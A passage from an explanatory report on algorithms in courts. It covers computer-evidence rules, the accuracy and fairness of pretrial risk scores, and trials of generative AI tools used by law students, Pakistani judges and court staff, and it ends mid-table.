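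Probable Futures, a university research project, wants the burden to fall on developers and the prosecution. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a compromise in the Lords that would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would avoid a hearing about every phone, though defendants would still need enough information to make a reasonable challenge. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and pointed out that those countries' criminal courts were still functioning.

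Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which a committee of judges and lawyers can change without a new act of Parliament. Changing the rules may not be enough. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record that the committee agreed in June 2026 that its rules couldn't determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers also comes from the common law, so the same limit might apply. The rules could still require the prosecution to disclose known faults early. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect in October, didn't change the rules on computer evidence.

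## Whether risk scores improve judges' decisions

A risk assessment instrument, like a DNA program, gives a court a number, but the number is about a future event, so the judge can't check it at the hearing. The court learns only later whether a defendant labelled "medium risk" came back for trial.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a risk tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with it. They compare these questions to the stages of testing a drug, an idea they take from Kleinberg and colleagues. The first stage shows that the drug is basically safe, the second compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment, and the last measures outcomes in large numbers of patients. A risk tool can pass the first stage but fail the second because judges already have the information it provides. It can pass the second but fail the last because judges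 ignore it, or because the decision it informs has little effect on what defendants do.

### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

Most of the debate has been about two American instruments. One of them, COMPAS, is a commercial product that courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it uses more than 130 undisclosed variables. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's supreme court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS scores, with warnings attached.

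The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is simpler. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. It uses nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge and record, but not race or gender, and a clerk can add up its whole-number weights. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each on a scale of 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violence. Separate local rules then turn these scores into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. The PSA is still in daily use. San Francisco's pretrial service completed 8,134 assessments in 2025, according to the Superior Court of California (2026).

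### How well the scores predict

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, can be a very misleading measure of a risk tool. If 5% of released defendants commit a violent crime, a tool that labels everybody safe is right 95% of the time but doesn't help a judge tell which defendants are dangerous.

Researchers usually report a risk score's AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who did what the score is meant to predict, such as missing court, had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose two defendants who missed court had scored 6 and 3, and three who returned had scored 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each defendant who missed court with each who returned gives six pairs. The 6 is higher than all three of the returners' scores and the 3 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or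 about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

In a review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, a typical tool would therefore score the first higher 64 to 73% of the time. Another review, of nine instruments used at sentencing, found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. The scores have some predictive value, but a judge who treats "high risk" as a forecast about one person will often be wrong.

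The AUC measures only how well the scores rank defendants, while calibration measures whether the stated risks match what happens. If a tool gives 200 defendants a 10% risk of missing a hearing, about 20 of them should miss one. Suppose a county adopts a well-calibrated tool, then starts sending text reminders that halve the number of missed hearings. The tool may still rank defendants as well as before, so its AUC would hardly change, but every risk it reports would be about double the true risk. Judges who see a percentage need good calibration more than a good AUC, yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

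### What to predict, and where to draw the line

Researchers can't observe crime directly, so they usually train and test these tools on new arrests or convictions. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods sell drugs. Police arrest half of the sellers in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. A tool trained on those records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky (10% against 5%). Leaving out the address wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the heavier policing also gives people in the first neighbourhood longer arrest records. A calibration test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would use the same arrests.

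Missed hearings are a better outcome to predict than arrests because the court records them itself, so the data don't depend on what the police do. But a defendant who missed a hearing because they were in hospital counts the same as one who fled.

The developer, or the court that buys the tool, also has to choose the cut-off for "high risk". Let p be the chance that a defendant will miss court if released, and let k be the number of needless detentions the court would accept to prevent one missed hearing. Jailing 100 defendants with risk p prevents 100p missed hearings and needlessly jails 100(1 − p) people. The court should think this worthwhile only if

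(1 − p) ÷ p < k, which is the same as p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

A court that would accept one needless detention to prevent one missed hearing should detain people whose risk of missing a hearing is above 50%, while a court that would accept four should detain people above 20%. A developer who ships a tool with preset cut-offs has chosen that number, perhaps without noticing.

### Why one tool can't be fair in every sense

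In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true of the same tool.

In a hypothetical example, a tool scores two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 30 will. For both groups, the tool has a precision of 0.6, so 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend. Its miss rate is 0.4, so it labels 40% of the eventual reoffenders low risk.

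| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 30 | 18 |
| Everyone labelled high risk (previous row ÷ 0.6) | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high risk but won't reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| Everyone who won't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 12 ÷ 70 ≈ 17% |

A person in group A who was never going to reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the "high risk" label as a similar person in group B. Nobody programmed this in. With b for the share who reoffend (the base rate), the general formula is

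false positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rate b is also the same or the tool never wrongly labels anyone high risk.

A developer could make the false positive rates match, but only by making the tool worse in another way. Wrongly labelling 28 people in group B instead of 12 would raise that group's false positive rate to 40%. Precision for group B would then fall to 18 ÷ 46, or 39%, so a judge would have to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's group. This change also wouldn't help anyone in group A. Raising the cut-off for group A would help those who won't reoffend, but the tool would miss more of those who will.

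Neither side of the COMPAS dispute could have won it with better data.

The evidence on real tools is incomplete. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial instruments predicted about equally well across racial groups in most of 11 studies, though three found weaker predictions for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that this research mostly tests whether a score means the same thing in each group, so comparing false positive rates might give different results. Leaving out a sensitive characteristic can also be unfair. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores gender can overstate women's risk.

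### Do the tools predict better than judges?

One well-known study suggested that COMPAS predicts reoffending only slightly better than laypeople do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts how Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants' predictions were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. But they learned after each answer whether they were right, and judges don't get that feedback. People did considerably worse in later experiments without it.

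Comparing a tool with real judges is harder, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers can't safely assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have based the decision on something that isn't in the record, such as a threat he made in court.

Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using courts' random assignment of cases to judges, which gives lenient and strict judges similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is known, and use an algorithm to remove the ten with the highest predicted risk, as if they had been jailed. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 without guessing how jailed defendants would have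 behaved if released.

For the remaining ten defendants, whom even the lenient judge jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how much the judges knew that wasn't in the data. In their simulation, the algorithm could cut crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

The study also found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. An algorithm trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning but not their day-to-day inconsistency.

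Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's in those cases improved results, but whether to replace every decision depended on how much weight one gives to the harm of jailing people needlessly.

### The field trial in Dane County

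None of this shows what happens when a judge receives a score as advice. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) reviewed 22 studies of courts that adopted risk tools and found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37%. That would lower a rate of 50% to about 39%, a large change. But the tools may not have caused it, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and a court that adopts a risk tool may already be trying to jail fewer people.

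Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge and the lawyers received the scores and recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. In each hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

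| | Judge without the advice | Judge with the advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the advice about 70% of the time, but their decisions matched it almost as often when they hadn't seen it. Seeing the advice raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points and left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged.

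The researchers could also compare the judge's errors with and without the advice, even though nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose each half of the trial contained 700 people who would have caused no trouble if released. If the judge released 600 of them without the advice and 620 with it, the advice spared 20 people unnecessary cash bail. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the 700, because random assignment makes that number about the same in both halves. They only need to count the people who were released and caused no trouble. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the number of people needlessly given cash bail or the number released who then caused trouble.

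The study also compared the judge's decisions with what would have happened if the court had simply followed the PSA. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%, and following it would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often. For missed hearings, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable if one unnecessary cash bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed hearing. Below that ratio, it was unclear from the data which was better.

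That result doesn't prove the judge was better at predicting, because the recommendation depends on the local rules as well as the scores. More lenient rules would have led to fewer recommendations for cash bail without changing anyone's score. When the researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, its answers were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on the full trial. The scores changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crimes, 45% were given a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. But overall, 28% of defendants whose scores the judge saw were accused of new crimes, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed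 hearings, days in jail and racial differences didn't change significantly either.

The researchers offer two likely explanations. First, defendants with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores, so the PSA gave the judge little useful information. This comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so it may understate how well the tool identifies the riskiest defendants. Second, they estimate that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

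If the second explanation is right, any tool could have had only a limited effect. If the advice changed 56 decisions in every 1,000 and 5% of those defendants responded, it would have changed the behaviour of about three people in every 1,000. Even with perfect predictions, judges would have found it hard to improve outcomes. The trial doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, because that concerned jail, which does stop people from missing court or committing crimes outside.

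### Virginia judges had other goals

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent crimes, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just on either side of the cut-off for being recommended an alternative to prison, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

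The scores influenced judges' decisions, although judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Incarceration for nonviolent offenders didn't fall overall, because longer sentences for people with high scores cancelled out shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. They reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2024.

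Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges were often lenient with them because they considered them less to blame. Using the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed the tool fully, the increase would have been 15 points. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count each lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old as a mistake, when the judge may have known the risk and accepted it.

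Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies, including Kleinberg and colleagues', may have overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason. The objection is stronger for sentencing than for bail, because the bail judges in Kleinberg's data were supposed to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest, though some may still have been reluctant to jail teenagers.

The scores were also of little use for predicting who would reoffend. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

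### Some judges beat the algorithm

A judge who overrides a risk score may know something useful or may just be guessing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to distinguish these cases in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm recommended release or detention, and judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

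The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look better or worse just for being stricter than the algorithm. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 83 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested. They used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, as Kleinberg and colleagues had.

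About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random whom to override, but 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had allegedly committed a violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such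 as race. These explanations are tentative because the better group had only about six judges.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA. Part of the reason is that the Dane County study didn't hold the rate of cash bail fixed in its comparison. The mid-Atlantic city had also built and updated its algorithm using data on local defendants. Its judges had little chance to learn anything extra, because they usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes and rarely asked the defendant a question. Judges who hear from both lawyers may have better reasons to override a score.

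### Ignoring advice and hiding behind it

Automation bias doesn't appear to be widespread among these judges. They rejected a lot of advice, and in Virginia the scores' influence faded over time. But a low rate of agreement doesn't rule it out, because a judge who ignores good advice in ten cases could still follow bad advice in an eleventh.

Judges may also follow a recommendation without believing it. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the public can blame the judge, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks they gave judges "reputational cover", which could change a decision even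 if the judge learned nothing new about the defendant.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior afterward. Missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed.

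The same risk information can have opposite effects on judges' decisions depending on the defendant's wealth. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with an estimate of their risk. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. A developer who tested only the formula would miss this effect.

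Making judges follow the score would prevent both good and bad overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, it would probably have reduced missed hearings and new arrests. It would have led to more unnecessary cash bail in Dane County and more young people in prison in Virginia. A court could instead allow overrides only by judges who make good ones, as Angelova and colleagues' results might suggest. To identify those judges, it would need records similar to theirs, which covered about 610 cases per judge over almost three and a half years, and the cases would have to be assigned close to randomly.

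## Whether generative tools help or mislead lawyers and judges

A lawyer can look up every case a generative tool cites as soon as she has the draft, whereas a court must wait months to learn whether a risk score was right. The tool helps her if it saves more time than she spends finding its mistakes, but any she misses will mislead her.

### Law students work faster with AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which law students worked on six assignments, including a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) and a non-disclosure agreement. Students used no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering) or Vincent AI (a legal product that retrieves sources and writes from them). LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports the results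 for the 127 students.

| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quality gain, in four of the six assignments | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, in five of the six | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 11 | 3 |

The work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Students using o1-preview also produced deeper legal analysis in three assignments. But the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, and neither improved the non-disclosure agreement. Clients may appreciate clearer writing, but it can also make a wrong argument more persuasive.

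Students also make things up without AI. According to the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, their work contained roughly as many hallucinations when they used Vincent AI as when they used no AI.

The published article reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, which is more than the separate figures for quality and time imply. Work that is 28% better and takes 28% less time gives about 78% more quality per hour (1.28 ÷ 0.72). The higher figure may come from averaging each student's own ratio, since a few very fast students could raise that average. Neither developer funded the study, though both let the students use their tools for free.

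*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported an earlier trial, in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The later trial used tools from 2024, so today's models might do even better.

A second Minnesota team studied how using AI affects students' own reasoning. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes their trial, in which about 100 students summarised a set of legal materials, applied them to a client's problem and then revised the resulting memo. Students who used AI for the summary did that part 50% to 70% better. Everyone then wrote the analysis without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. This is encouraging, but they may have started from better notes, so the trial doesn't show that they would reason better about a new problem.

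In the last stage, everyone revised with AI. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of this would probably have happened without AI, because a draft that got a high mark partly by luck tends to get a lower one next time. No group revised without AI for comparison. A lawyer with a good draft can protect herself by keeping the old version and accepting changes one at a time.

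### Pakistan gives its judges a chatbot

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built by combining OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 working trial judges into three groups: 1,197 got the chatbot and a course on using it in court work, 180 got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course.

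Training judges to use the tool greatly increased how much they used it. Those who received this training sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 from judges who had the tool but took only the general course. Trained judges also more often asked the chatbot to improve or summarise a text, and less often asked it open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check.

Court records were available only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges who received the tool and training early. In the median district, this share was about 20%, and the estimated effect was 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3%. The rate of appeals hardly changed.

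The estimate is promising but surprisingly large. If one judge in five produced the whole increase, each must have resolved about 32% more cases. Yet trained judges sent only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, while the average judge in the study decided about 27 cases a week. The trained judges may have reused the chatbot's wording in many judgments or shared it with colleagues. Or districts where more judges signed up may already have been getting faster, although the researchers found that districts with more and fewer trained judges looked similar beforehand. The study had only one year of records after the rollout.

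The appeal rate is also a weak test of whether the extra decisions were right. It covers appeals within the district courts, and the researchers expect to wait several years to see how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

The researchers also used a GPT model to compare the writing in judgments by the same judge from before and after the course, without telling it which was which. It preferred the later judgment in 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the control group. A model might favour prose that sounds like its own, but two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The judges had submitted the judgments themselves, so they may have picked their better ones.

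### Mistakes that are easy and hard to catch

If the defence lawyer in the robbery case asks a generative tool whether a folded knife is a dangerous weapon, the answer can mislead her in at least four ways.

| Error | Example | How she can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case | No court ever decided the appeal that the tool cites | Look up the citation |
| A real case, misquoted | The appeal exists, but the quoted sentence isn't in it | Open the decision and search for the words |
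| A real case that doesn't support the point | The sentence is there, but the court was describing the defence's argument before rejecting it | Read enough to know what the court held |
| A missing case | A higher court later held the opposite | Do the research again |

Of the errors generative tools make, an invented case is the most embarrassing and the easiest to find. A relevant case that the tool leaves out is the hardest to find, because everything on the page may be correct. A defense lawyer could open every link, confirm every quotation and still lose the argument because of a decision she has never heard of. The prosecutor may point out the omission, but in a case where the other side has no lawyer, probably nobody will.

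Legal products such as JudgeGPT retrieve real documents to prevent these errors. JudgeGPT's developers cut every judgment and statute into passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When a judge asks a question, a search program ranks the passages by how well their words match the question and adds the top ten to the prompt. The model is instructed to cite only the cases it has received, and it writes an answer with footnotes linking to the passages.

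Invented cases become less likely because the model is given the names of real ones, and a user who opens the footnote will see at once if the case is missing. But a keyword search for "folded knife" may rank a decision about a "closed pocketknife" too low to reach the top ten, and then the model has to answer without it. Splitting documents into passages can also separate the defence's argument from the court's rejection of it 2,000 words later, so the model may receive only the argument.

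Software can also prevent most misquotations. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model first picks out quotations that bear on a question. An ordinary program then looks for each quotation in the original file and replaces it with the exact text, or discards it if there is no match. The model then writes its answer from the quotations that remain. The program can do this because it only has to compare text. It can't tell whether a quotation proves the point or whether another page contradicts it.

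### How often the tools get it wrong

The best-known error rates come from *Hallucination-Free?*, in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested research products whose vendors had advertised that retrieval would eliminate hallucinations. They found that Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so these figures aren't rates of invented cases.

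The study first came out in 2024, and the products have changed since, so its rates are out of date. More recent results are better, though they measure different things. In a Stanford study from June 2026, AI models and 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law. According to Leodex's *Stanford Study*, the AI answers won about 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons. Reviewers flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors'. This suggests that a lawyer who asks a colleague instead of a model isn't necessarily safer. But questions from a contracts course have well-known answers, while lawyers usually use research tools when they don't know where to find the answer.

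Even a low error rate produces many errors if people use a tool often. If 2% of answers contain a serious mistake and the mistakes are independent, a lawyer who relies on 50 answers has a 64% chance of encountering at least one.

AI mistakes, including those from specialist products, still reach the courts. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The lawyer apparently used the tool after August 2025, well after the versions that Magesh and colleagues tested.

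False citations by judges appear in the news less often than those by lawyers, but they can do more harm. If a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, her opponent and the judge each have a chance to notice. When the false cases are in the judgment, as a newspaper reported of one in Quebec, the losing side may have to appeal to get them corrected. Until then, the judgment is a real authority that other lawyers can cite.

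The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions involving hallucinated material, and news stories often quote its total. The total can't show how likely a lawyer's AI-assisted brief is to contain a false citation, because nobody knows how many such briefs lawyers file. If that number grew tenfold while the error rate halved, the database would grow five times as fast even though the tools had improved. The database also includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. Invented cases are easy to notice, so the database probably provides little evidence of how often lawyers rely on real cases that don't support their point, and almost none about relevant cases they missed.

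### "The user must check everything"

Courts and vendors usually tell users to check the output for these errors, as Pakistan's supreme court told judges to do with JudgeGPT. Lawyers seem to find the checking a bigger obstacle than the errors. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) includes a survey of 72 lawyers who use AI. When asked what would most increase their use, 35% chose easier checking and 21% chose better accuracy.

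In a hypothetical example, a lawyer needs three hours to research and write a memo that cites 12 cases. With a generative tool, she has a draft in ten minutes. Confirming that each case exists and contains the quoted words takes two minutes per case, so she finishes in 34 minutes. If she also reads each case for 15 minutes to make sure it supports her point, she needs another three hours. The tool has then saved her no time, and she still hasn't looked for cases it missed.

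She would probably compromise by reading the three or four cases that matter most. That is sensible, but it isn't checking everything.

The trial by Worledge and colleagues is the best evidence on how such checking works in a court with too little time. It concerns default judgments, which a court gives when the defendant never responds. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff usually have to find problems that an opponent would otherwise point out, such as a debt that is too old or an amount that is wrong. Staff handle up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. The average file has 55 pages, which leaves them less than five seconds a page.

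A study of 188 default judgments found that the court had missed problems. It should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases and awarded less in 10%, and 32% involved an error that the company should have corrected before the court granted judgment.

The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and had each review 12 of these files against seven legal requirements. A randomly chosen half also saw the AI tool's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the page they came from.

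| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average accuracy on a requirement | about 88% | about 94% |
| Average time per requirement | about 49 seconds | about 37 seconds |
| Found a defect that should block the judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Found a defect that should reduce the amount | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The students were faster and more accurate when they checked the tool's work than when they did the work from scratch. There were too few defects to draw firm conclusions about any one kind, and the students missed two serious ones even with the tool's help.

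The tool saved the most time when students had to find a fact in the file, such as the date of the last payment. A student might have to read dozens of pages to find that date but can confirm it with one click. The gain was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when students had to piece together several sales to trace who had owned the debt. Legal research is even less like finding a date, because no single file contains every relevant decision.

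The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but accepted some that students without the tool avoided. They must also have rejected some of its correct recommendations, because their accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than the tool's. A court might therefore consider skipping the human review, since on these figures it would lose little accuracy on average. But the review is meant to protect people who aren't there to object, and somebody has to be responsible if the court takes their wages by mistake.

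The trial probably understates the risk that hurried staff would accept the tool's recommendations without opening the links. Students had up to ten minutes per file, and even with the tool they spent a little over four minutes in total on the seven requirements, slightly more than court staff now spend. Accepting the recommendations unchecked could still be better than current practice. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although six had defects serious enough to block the judgment. But if the court used the saved time to give each reviewer more files, the accuracy seen in the trial might not last.

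### When there is nothing to look up

Lawyers and judges can check an AI model's answer only if there is a source to check it against. One American appeals judge asked AI models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He described the answer as helpful, though the court decided the case on other grounds. The judge can't look up whether such an answer is right, because the question is what people mean by the word. He can rephrase the question and see if the answer changes, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

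Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for interpreting legal texts in judges' chambers. Some judges also worry about how using AI looks to the public. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote in a footnote that the public must not perceive that "federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools", according to Legal Tech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges' AI Use* (2026).

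Researchers can compare how models and judges decide the same invented case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Comparing the four combinations shows which of these facts changes the outcome.

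GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students in the original experiment had decided the same way, but judges had been influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. The 31 judges were split among four versions of the experiment, about eight per version, so the size of sympathy's effect on judges is very uncertain.

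University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a follow-up. Judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same strictness on a larger scale. They compared three models from different companies with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored whether the result was just when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice, while people tended to balance the two. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

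Strict rule-following would have given the asylum seekers in Miami more equal chances. Sympathy can also be unfair, because judges may find it easier to sympathise with defendants who are articulate, well dressed or like themselves. The model applied the law as written better than the judges did in the war crimes appeal, where the defendant's likeability was irrelevant to whether the lower court had followed precedent.

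But the Japanese tenant would have lost his room under the same strictness for letting his son stay there, because judges created the exception that saved him and Article 612 doesn't contain it. Posner makes a similar point about the law students, who also applied the rules rigidly, by asking "Would you want law students to be judges?" If every court relied on the same strict model, one misreading of a statute could also affect everyone, as in the robodebt scheme.

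The disagreement is partly about which facts should count. Both sides could accept that a judge should ignore a defendant's charm but may consider whether a tenant betrayed his landlord's trust. The strict model would look good in an experiment that varied only charm and bad in one that varied only trust, so a more useful test would include both kinds of fact and check whether the decision-maker can tell them apart.

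Deciding between two outcomes is also easier than writing a judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how models performed on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models reliably summarised the facts and spotted missing formalities, but the experienced judges who marked their answers found "cardinal errors" in legal logic and procedure. One warned that a model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models may well pass, but the warning would still apply to any errors they made, since a busy judge is more likely to sign a draft that reads like a good judgment.

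Posner adds that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The same is true of the bail judges who said they ignored the prosecutor's recommendation and then followed it. But, as with a risk formula, somebody can rerun a model with one fact changed to see whether the stated reason made a difference.

Katz and Zamir's results suggest also testing different wordings of the instruction at the same time. The models moved from one extreme to the other depending on whether the instruction mentioned law or justice, so whoever writes it may decide the case. JudgeGPT's developers wrote its instruction, and users can't see or edit it.

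## Who answers for a system's assumptions

The wording of JudgeGPT's instruction is one of many choices that developers make and judges may never see. Some are purely technical, such as which programming language to use. Others are choices that a defence lawyer would want to contest if a judge announced them in court, such as detaining anyone with more than a 20% chance of missing a hearing. If a developer has built that threshold into a bail tool, the defence lawyer may not know it's there.

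| Choice | Example | Who could properly make it | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
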